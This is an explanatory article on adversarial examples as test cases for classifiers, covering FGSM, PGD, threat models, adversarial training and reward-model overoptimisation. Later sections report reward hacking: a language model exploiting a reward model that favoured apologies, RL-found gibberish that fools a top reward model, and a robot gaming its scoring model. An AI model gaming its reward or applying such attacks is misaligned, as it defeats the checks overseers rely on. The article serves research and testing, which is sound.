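# Adversarial examples as test cases for neural network classifiers

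## What adversarial examples are and how they are made

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. The best-known ones are photographs that an image classifier labels correctly until someone changes their pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The classifier then gives the altered picture a wrong label, often with high confidence. Most of the research uses the term in this narrower sense, where every adversarial example is made from an unaltered picture, usually called the seed image.

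Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, but the practice is older. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace the published research back to 2004, when computer scientists got spam past simple filters by changing the emails. That early work dealt with security systems, such as spam and virus detectors, and didn't look for the smallest change that would fool them. The 2013 paper did, using networks that classify photographs of things like dogs and buses, so adversarial examples could now matter even to engineers who had no attackers to worry about.

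Adversarial examples are awkward evidence for anyone testing a classifier, because a tester can generate thousands of them on demand but ordinary use is unlikely to produce them. Some researchers want to validate classifiers by searching for the worst input they can find. Others would rather collect failures that occur in use, and still others want proofs and statistical bounds instead. All of them use the same few definitions and algorithms.

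### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, x. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so x has 784 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as frogs and trucks, takes 3,072 numbers. Images in ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, take many more. The classifier is a function f that maps x to one label from a fixed set. A neural network does this by computing a probability for each label and returning the most probable one. These probabilities depend on the network's parameters θ, a large set of adjustable numbers.

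The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly the network does on an image x whose correct label is y. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over a set of labelled images.

The gradient of the loss gives, for each adjustable number, how fast the loss rises when that number increases slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters θ to adjust them so that the loss falls, while the images stay fixed. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image so that the loss rises. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so anyone who can train a network has the tools to attack it.

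A network can have low loss on its training images and still do badly on new ones, so developers keep some labelled images back and measure the error on this held-out data. Serban and colleagues point out that the statistical theory behind this practice assumes that the training images, the held-out images and the images the network later classifies all come independently from one distribution. An adversarial example breaks this assumption because someone deliberately chose it with the model in mind.

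### Two meanings of "validation"

The word "validation" means one thing in machine learning and another in engineering, and confusing the two can make a modest result sound like a safety claim. In machine learning, validation data are the held-out images that developers use while they are still deciding things like how large the network should be and how long to train it. The EU's AI Act uses the term the same way. Its definitions, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describe validation data as data for evaluating a trained system and for tuning its settings and learning process. The Act uses a separate term, "testing data", for the data used in the independent evaluation that confirms a system's expected performance before it goes on the market.

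Engineers use "validation" in a wider sense. *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definition from the quality standard ISO 9000, in which validating a system means confirming, with objective evidence, that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. A held-out set can be only part of that evidence, because somebody must also show that the set is relevant to the intended use.

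Adversarial examples have been used as test cases in the tuning sense almost from the start. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used them to decide when to stop training a network on MNIST. The network's error on the ordinary validation digits had levelled off, but its error on adversarial versions of those digits was still changing, so they used the adversarial error instead. The final networks misread an average of 0.782% of the ordinary test digits, the best result then reported for that version of the task. This was a sensible use of adversarial inputs, but it didn't test whether the network was fit for any particular job. That harder question is usually what people have in mind when they ask if a classifier is safe, and it belongs to the engineering sense.

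### The smallest change that fools a network

Szegedy and colleagues wrote the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. Take an image x with every pixel value between 0 and 1, pick a wrong label l, and find the change r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ xᵢ + rᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel value i.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The condition f(x + r) = l means that the network must give the changed image the chosen wrong label l. The range condition keeps every pixel value of x + r within the limits for a valid image. The solution is the closest image to x that the network labels l.

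Nobody can solve this exactly for a network of any size. The label f(x + r) jumps from one value to another and offers no slope to follow. So they swapped the condition on the label for a penalty:

minimise c · |r| + L(x + r, l) subject to the same range condition.

The loss now refers to the wrong label l, which means that a low value makes l more probable. The constant c sets the price of distance. For a given c they ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients and, in this version, holds every variable inside a fixed range. A search over c then looked for the value that gives a small change which still produces the label l. (The paper asks for the minimum such c. As the formula stands, a higher price buys a shorter change, so the value one wants is the highest c that still works.)

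If the loss were convex, the method would find the smallest change that works. But a neural network's loss has many local minima, and the optimiser may settle in one that isn't the lowest. The size of the change it finds is therefore only an upper bound on the smallest size that works.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reports that the method worked on every image tried. In a test on AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, the researchers picked correctly classified photographs at random and altered them until the network labelled all of them "ostrich". They discarded none afterwards. The average distortion over 64 examples, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a 0-to-1 scale, was 0.0065, which is less than two steps out of the 255 in an ordinary image file.

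The MNIST experiments compared adversarial changes with random noise as a control. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units each misread 1.64% of the test digits and none of the training digits. Adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Gaussian noise on the same digits caused no errors at a standard deviation of 0.1, well above the adversarial distortion, and caused errors on 5% of them at 0.3. A tester who used only random noise at these levels would have passed the network.

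This model's ordinary test error did not reveal its weakness either. Of the six models compared on MNIST, it needed the least distortion to fail completely. The model that needed the most, 0.14, was a heavily constrained linear classifier that already got 20% of the undistorted test digits wrong.

### Transfer from one network to another

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues tested the digits they had altered for each model on the other five. Digits altered for the 100-unit network caused 28.9% errors in a lightly constrained linear classifier, 6.6% in a similar network with 200 units per layer, and 2% in a model built on an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its own input). These rates need to be compared with each model's error rate on unaltered digits. The heavily constrained linear classifier misread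 21.1% of the same altered digits, but it also misread 21.2% of the unaltered training digits, so its error rate is not evidence of strong transfer.

A cleaner test of transfer used separate training data. Two networks learned from one half of the 60,000 MNIST training images, and a third learned from the other half. Each misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test digits. The table gives the error rates of all three on test digits altered to fool one of them.

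| Test digits altered to fool | Network A (first half) | Network B (first half, different layer sizes) | Network C (second half, same layer sizes as A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| None: random noise of 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A, change enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, change enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
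| C, change enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| None: random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size of about 0.06, the changes transferred poorly to a network trained on entirely different images, causing an error rate of 5.9% against a baseline of roughly 2%. The smallest change that alters a label moves an image only just across the boundary between two labels, and another network's boundary lies in a slightly different place. Enlarging the same changes to 0.1 raised the error rate to 43%, while random noise of equal size still had almost no effect. So the weakness is not an accident of one network's training, although how much of it transfers depends heavily on how far past the boundary the attacker moves the image.

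### Fixing the size of the change

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper of 2013 that went online four years later, came to a similar method from computer security. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) credits the two groups with independent discoveries. The classifier in this second paper has only two classes, legitimate and malicious, and computes a number g(x) that is negative for inputs it accepts as legitimate. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and solves

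minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d is some measure of distance and d_max a limit fixed in advance. The algorithm takes a small step against the gradient of g, checks the distance, moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region if it has strayed outside, and repeats until g stops falling.

Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label in advance and looked for the smallest change to the input that would produce it. Here the attacker fixes the size of the change and makes the classifier's error as large as possible. Most later testing follows this form, I suspect because it gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a change of that size can fool the classifier.

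 Within a stated limit, either the attack got through or it did not.

Biggio and colleagues tried the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, which counted how often certain keywords occurred in a file. Deleting content tends to break a PDF, so they let the attacker only add keywords. Five to ten additions almost always got a file past a linear classifier. People don't look at a PDF's keywords, so the limit on additions represents the attacker's effort rather than what a person would notice. Neural networks appeared much harder to evade, but this is a poor reason to trust them, because the difficulty came mainly from regions where their gradients were almost zero and the search stalled.

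For images, the limit is nearly always on the change's norm, a standard measure of its size. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length already described. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many others change. The largest norm allowed is the attack's perturbation budget, written ε. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, uses the customary budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet.

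These budgets allow quite different changes to an image. Under the ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, an attacker can change all 3,072 values by 8 steps out of 255. This change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Under the ℓ2 budget, an attacker who leaves all other values alone can change one value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Results under one norm therefore cannot substitute for results under the other. Both norms are only rough proxies for what people notice, and Serban and colleagues call the choice of measure an open question.

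### One step, or many

With an ℓ∞ budget in hand, Goodfellow and colleagues could replace the slow L-BFGS search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The term ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The sign function reduces each component of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

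A made-up image with three pixels shows the arithmetic. Let x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.5), and let a linear classifier compute the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.4, with the label "cat" if s is positive and "dog" otherwise. The score is 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the label is "cat". Suppose that label is correct, so the loss rises as the score falls. An attacker can lower the score by reducing the first and third pixels and increasing the second, so the signs of the changes are (−1, +1, −1). With ε = 0.1, the new image is (0.5, 0.4, 0.4) and its score is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.2, which changes the label to "dog". Each pixel changed by only 0.1, but together the changes lowered the score by 0.6. A real image has thousands of pixels whose effects can add up in the same way, which is the core of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why networks misclassify such inputs.

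On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the method raised one network's error rate to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this seemingly large value of ε by arguing that MNIST pixels are in effect either ink or no ink, and that people can read the altered digits without trouble.

One step is exact for a linear classifier, but the loss of a deep network bends, and the best direction at the start may be wrong halfway along. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Each step is

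xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For ℓ∞ this only means clipping each pixel value to within ε of its original, and in practice to the range from 0 to 1 as well.

For the three-pixel image, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.06, the first step gives (0.54, 0.36, 0.44), with a score of 0.04, and the label is still "cat". The second step would give (0.48, 0.42, 0.38), where every pixel has moved by 0.12, so the projection clips it to (0.5, 0.4, 0.4). This is the same point that the single-step attack reached, because the gradient of a linear classifier has the same signs everywhere. In a deep network, the two attacks usually reach different points.

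PGD commonly starts from a random point within the budget, and a tester can rerun it from others. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. They took this as evidence, though not proof, that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

### What the attacker wants and knows

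A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong label and raises the loss on the correct one, as in the fast gradient sign method. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label, such as "ostrich", and lowers the loss on that label, so the plus sign in front of the step becomes a minus. Targeted attacks are more demanding, since every successful targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted one.

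In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can only submit inputs and read the outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change between queries. If the model returns only a label, some attacks search along the boundary between two labels, and according to NIST, recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also use a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model, creating adversarial examples against it, and submitting them to the real target. Biggio and colleagues did this with a substitute trained on only 100 files and evaded the PDF detectors almost as often as they did with full knowledge.

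Testers can reasonably assume white-box access because they normally have the model on their own computer, whereas a criminal is less likely to have it. NIST says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test against the worst case.

### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The obvious remedy is to train on the inputs that cause the errors. Adversarial training does this continually, making new adversarial examples against the network as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on ordinary digits and the loss on digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, and the error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues stated the aim in a more general form:

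find the θ that minimises the average, over images and labels (x, y), of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum runs over all changes δ within the budget.

The attack solves the inner maximization, and training solves the outer minimization. In practice PGD only approximates the maximum, so the network is trained only against the adversarial examples that PGD finds. Adversarial training also requires a network with more capacity. Small networks that could learn MNIST well from ordinary images sometimes gave every image the same label when trained adversarially.

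Measuring the outcome takes two numbers. For n test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, write 1{…} for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Then

clean accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1{f(xᵢ) = yᵢ}

robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1{f(xᵢ + δᵢ) = yᵢ}, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε,

where δᵢ is the most damaging change that a stated attack found for image i. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any help counts against both. If the attack were perfect, robust accuracy would be the share of test images that no permitted change can spoil. Real attacks miss some changes, so the measured figure can be too high and never too low.

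Results on the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD show how much the choice of attack matters. Every row uses the same network and the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made on a copy trained only on ordinary images | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made on an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| Fast gradient sign method, white-box | 56.1% |
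| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

Someone who ran only the weakest of these attacks could have reported that a network loses barely a percentage point of accuracy under attack. Public leaderboards address this by running the same attacks on every model. *RobustBench* (2020) uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. In March 2021, its leading CIFAR-10 model at the same budget of 8/255 had 92.23% clean accuracy and 66.56% robust accuracy. The model classified about one test image in four correctly before the attacks but incorrectly after them.

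## The case for searching for the worst input during validation

A held-out test set measures how often a classifier errs on inputs like those in the set. It does this well when errors are common. If a classifier gets one image in fifty wrong, 10,000 test images will contain about 200 mistakes, which is enough to estimate the rate closely. Rare errors are much harder to measure. If a system fails with probability p on each independent test, the chance that N tests show at least one failure is

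1 − (1 − p)^N.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so the results will almost certainly be the same as for a system that never fails. Yet someone who has the model and searches for a failure may find one in minutes. The main argument for worst-case search is that a random sample with no failures can't rule out errors that are easy to find on purpose, so the tester should try to find them before anyone or anything else does.

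### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

The clearest demonstration comes from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), in which Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to tell apart two spheres in 500-dimensional space, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. Each input is a list of 500 numbers giving a random point on one of the spheres, and its label is the sphere it lies on. The task is artificial, but unlike with photographs, the correct label of every point is known exactly and all points on a sphere are equally likely. Random sampling could therefore also have found any error that a search finds on a sphere.

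The main network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and was trained on 50 million points. It then classified 20 million new points, 10 million from each sphere, without an error.

Next they attacked it with PGD, changing only the projection. After each step they rescaled the point to its original radius, which kept it on the sphere and left its correct label unchanged. The search found errors close to the starting points. From a random point on the inner sphere, the mean distance to the nearest error was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

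Nobody knows this network's true error rate, because 20 million tests without a failure give only an upper limit. Gilmer and colleagues put the rate at less than 1 in 10 million. A second 2018 paper, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues), cites the same experiment but gives a lower figure, less than 1 in 100 million. The 20 million samples can't establish that figure, because a network that erred once in 100 million points would pass all 20 million tests 82% of the time, and one that erred once in 20 million would still pass them all 37% of the time.

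If a classifier gets a fraction p of inputs wrong, a tester needs 1/p random samples to expect one error, and the chance of seeing at least one is then only about 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about three times as many samples.

| Error rate | Samples to expect one error | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 300 million |
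| 1 in 100 billion | 100 billion | 300 billion |

By contrast, one of the paper's searches used 100 random starting points and 1,000 gradient steps from each, or 100,000 steps in all.

### Where the errors hide

A simpler network shows how a classifier can be so accurate and still be wrong. It squares the values in its hidden layer, and after a rotation of the axes its decision boundary is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1.

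The network labels a point "inner" if the sum of its αᵢzᵢ² terms is below 1 and "outer" if it is above. It labels every point correctly exactly when every α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. Suppose α₁ is 1.2 and the others average 0.8. A random point on the inner sphere spreads its length over all 500 axes, so each z² is around 1/500 and the sum is about 0.8, which gives the right label. Where the inner sphere meets the first axis, z₁² is 1 and the rest are zero, so the sum is 1.2 and the label is wrong. Random points almost never land near there, but a search that follows the gradient moves towards it.

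Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points. Although 325 of its 500 coefficients were wrong, the network made no errors on 20 million test points. They used the coefficients to estimate its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. (A figure caption gives 10⁻¹¹ and 394 wrong coefficients, possibly for a different training run.) At a rate of 10⁻²⁰, a tester who drew a billion points a second would find one error about every 3,000 years on average. Training on 50 million points instead made every coefficient correct, so the errors were avoidable.

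In another run, the researchers started the network with perfect coefficients and continued ordinary training. Its average loss on test points kept falling while its worst loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps adversarial examples had reappeared. A developer who chose between versions of this network by average test loss would have picked one with a higher worst loss.

The paper also proves that errors on a sphere must be close to most points, whatever the classifier. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

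Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.10. To double it, the classifier would have to cut its error rate to about 1 in 600,000.

The theorem is about spheres, and it would be a mistake to extend it to photographs. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of MNIST digits and was an average distance of 6.59 from a digit, whereas the average distance for an ordinary network with 0.7% error was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows much more robust networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, likewise concludes that the sphere argument probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The case for searching doesn't require the theorem,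 only that a network can pass millions of random tests and still have errors that a short search will find.

Goodfellow, a co-author of both papers, goes further in a separate passage of *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. His co-authors expect a classifier that errs on a larger volume of inputs to be easier to attack. Goodfellow replies that this volume is usually irrelevant, and that security depends more on how easy the errors are to find, whether they can be repeated and whether other models share them. The fast gradient sign method produces one point per image, and most undefended networks misclassify these points even though together they have zero volume.

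### Rare failures with no attacker

The same approach works on systems that nobody is trying to fool. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand without falling and a simulated car that had learned to drive without hitting walls. It compared how many runs random testing and a guided search needed to find a failure, taking the median over five trained agents.

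| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 runs | 33 runs |
| Driving | 1,000 runs | 5 runs |

The search used a second network to predict, from the starting conditions, how likely a run was to end in failure. The finished humanoid agent rarely fell, which gave this network too few failures to learn from, so the researchers trained it on earlier versions of the agent that fell more often. To test the finished agent, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. The method assumes that the finished agent fails in roughly the same ways as the earlier versions. Every starting condition came from the ordinary distribution, so the failures could also occur without an attacker.

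A failure found this way doesn't show how often failures happen. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) notes that, for software in general, a counterexample shows that failure is possible, but not whether the failure rate meets a required limit. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks.

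Searching for the worst input doesn't show how often a classifier fails, but random testing often can't show this either. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car maker that needs fewer than one crash per 100 million miles and would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident of it. Even failure rates this low can matter, since a classifier that errs once in 100 million inputs will make about ten errors in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead proposes extrapolating from a modest test to the scale of deployment, but this works best when future inputs resemble past ones.

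### Reasons to attack one's own classifier

Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons for adversarial evaluation. The first is to defend against real attackers, such as people trying to get malware past detectors or forbidden pictures past filters. A test for this purpose should reflect what those people know and can do. The second is to measure worst-case behaviour. If a powerful adversary cannot make a system fail, that is strong evidence that unforeseen chance events won't either. The third is to compare machines with people. Networks match or exceed human accuracy on many benchmarks, yet small changes to the input can reduce a network to random guessing, far below what even an uninformed person would score. Adversarial tests therefore measure a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy misses, although they note that people with little time to look also seem vulnerable to some adversarial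 examples.

The need to know a classifier's worst-case performance is the most important reason to search for the worst input during validation, since it applies even to a classifier that nobody has a motive to attack. It also requires the strongest search. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) treats the result of any fixed attack as a proxy for the true worst case, useful only to the extent that the attack would find errors that exist. Many published attacks have turned out to be too weak to serve as that proxy.

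Robust accuracy is also less of a worst-case measure than it sounds, because it is an average over all the seed images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) objects that a figure of 90% robust accuracy does not show which samples are easiest to attack. It proposes an audit that searches for those samples and rates a failure as more severe when a smaller change causes it. This is a better use of the same attacks for someone who wants to know how badly a classifier can fail.

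### Necessary but not sufficient

Most of these attacks allow only small changes in pixel values, and critics object that few real attackers would limit themselves this way. Advocates of worst-case testing mostly agree, and treat robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement.

Let B be the set of all images within the perturbation budget of a seed image, and let S be the set of all altered versions of that image that the classifier should be able to handle. If B lies inside S, any error in B is also an error in S. But a classifier that makes no errors in B has still not been tested on the rest of S. For instance, shifting a photograph by one pixel hardly changes how it looks but usually takes it far outside B.

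Carlini and colleagues argue that a classifier that isn't robust to small changes will "almost certainly" not be robust under more realistic conditions either. The "almost" is needed because B doesn't always lie inside S. A vandal with stickers can alter a road sign but can't set each pixel of the camera's image, so some images in B may be out of the vandal's reach, and in such cases the claim is based on experience with networks rather than on logic.

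If the claim is right, the test can show that a classifier is inadequate but not that it is adequate, and a great many classifiers fail it. In *Position*, a paper on the slow progress of research into attacks and defences, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and describe even this "toy" problem as largely unsolved.

### When another system optimises the score

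The remaining argument needs neither a human attacker nor a small perturbation. Suppose a program generates many candidates and keeps the one that a classifier scores highest. The score of a candidate x is

s(x) = v(x) + e(x),

where v is its true value and e is the classifier's error. Choosing a high s favours candidates with a high v, but also candidates with a high e. The more candidates the program tries, the more extreme the errors it can find. A held-out test measures e on ordinary inputs, while the program ends up with inputs that it selected partly because e was large. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

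Choosing inputs this way can reach rare cases even when the goal isn't to find errors. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes programs that simulate the rules of a game and pass tests based on random play. If a faulty rule comes up with probability r in a random game, the probability that it never comes up in N games is (1 − r)^N. But competent players steer towards the positions where that rule matters.

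Developers of language models face this problem routinely. They train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of this method, warns that the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee good results, because the second step can shift the language model towards answers that were rare or absent in the reward model's data.

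Some overestimation is harmless. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the case where v and e are independent and normally distributed. With both averages at zero, the expected true value of a candidate with score s is

s · Var(v)/(Var(v) + Var(e)).

If the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of the true value, a candidate that scores 5 is worth 4 on average. The score is too high, but candidates with higher scores are still better on average. The search does real damage only if the errors get worse on inputs unlike the training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better from data in which that was true, and the search may then produce answers far longer than any in that data.

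To measure the damage, Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then generated n answers to a prompt, kept the one that an imitation scored highest, and checked it against the large model. The true score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the answers from the language model's original distribution. The true score rises until d reaches α/2β and then falls. The divergence grows slowly with the number of candidates: d is about 2.4 for 1,000 answers and 3.2 for 60,000. The researchers fitted the curve on runs of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

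More training data for the reward model helps, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the KL divergence worth using grows with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would add only about 2.3 to it, whatever the starting number, so a developer can't count on data collection to stay ahead of a much stronger search.

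### How far such a search goes

These results show that optimisation finds a classifier's errors, but not that it finds the strange inputs that deliberate attacks produce. The errors found in ordinary training have mostly been ones that a person could recognise. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies, which the language model exploited until training collapsed. In *CriticHack* (2026), a robot learned from a model that scored camera images of its attempts. The robot completed its task more often, but also handled the wrong object more often. The scoring model still separated successes from failures well overall, so checking its accuracy and the robot's success rate would not have revealed the problem.

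Many errors never matter in this way. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can move towards a bad output if that output scores higher than the best one, while a bad output with a middling score may only slow training down. An error on an input that the search never generates has no effect.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, tested whether a search could find plainly absurd inputs that fool a reward model. They attacked the model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. They had a language model write an answer, used a fixed mapping to turn its tokens (word fragments) into different text, and gave the resulting gibberish to the reward model. They then trained the language model with reinforcement learning to raise the score. The attack used only the reward model's scores, not its gradients or parameters.

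| Text given to the reward model | Mean score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish found with one mapping | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish found with another mapping | 43.78 | 100% |

The random tokens are an important control because they show that strange text in general scored badly. The search must therefore have found particular patterns that the reward model scored incorrectly. Szegedy and colleagues found the same contrast between random noise and adversarial changes to digits.

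Two features of the experiment also made gibberish easier to reach. The mapping took the text outside natural language from the start, and Zhang and colleagues left out the usual penalty for moving far from the original language model. The mapping probably mattered more, since Gao and colleagues also left out the penalty in nearly all their reinforcement learning and describe no comparable collapse into gibberish. However, Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for more capable models.

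A search seems to reach attack-like inputs when it can generate them, it gets a score for each attempt, and little keeps it near ordinary inputs. A program that adjusts pixels to raise an image classifier's score meets all three conditions and is in effect running PGD. A language model that starts from fluent text will usually find readable errors first. The argument from optimisation doesn't apply if a classifier only sorts the photographs that people happen to take and nothing selects those photographs by their scores. The reasons to search for that classifier's worst input are that it might face a real attacker and that a random sample would miss rare errors.

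## The case for testing on failures that occur in use

If we search for a classifier's worst input because someone may attack it, the search should cover the inputs an attacker would use. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues argue that most research on defences does not do this. They found well over fifty papers with roughly the same rules: the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data, may make only a change with a small norm, and wins if the classifier then gets the image wrong. Many of these papers gave security as their motive, but Gilmer and colleagues knew of none that both used these rules to protect a real system and worked out who would attack it.

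### Five kinds of attacker

To show what the usual rules leave out, Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit.

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, changed so that nobody can tell it from the original | None that they found convincing |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
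| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Wearing a disguise to get past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain message or does a certain job | Sending spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

Someone who pirates a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will accept a cropped picture, a wide border or a recording of a television. A person in disguise needs a face that guards accept as real, but it doesn't have to resemble their own. A spammer doesn't start from any particular email. In the last two cases, the size of the change is meaningless because there is no original to measure it from.

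Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attack would work only if nobody could tell the altered image from the original, and they couldn't find one. Subtlety often helps attackers, since a subtle attack may go unnoticed for longer and is easier to deny. But if the subtle version fails, they can make a more obvious change or start from another image, neither of which the usual test allows.

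### The fallen stop sign

Gilmer and colleagues found that the most common example in the papers they reviewed was a stop sign altered slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. They point out that a person who wants to cause a crash could cover the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign, or knock it over. These methods require no knowledge of machine learning and work in any weather and from any angle, whereas a subtle alteration takes expertise and may not fool the car's classifier.

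A self-driving car has to cope with stop signs that blow over, junctions that lack the sign they should have, and people wearing T-shirts with road signs on them. Its designers must therefore already make it safe when the classifier misses a sign. For this reason, Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a classifier that misreads more ordinary signs in exchange for resisting changes nobody can see.

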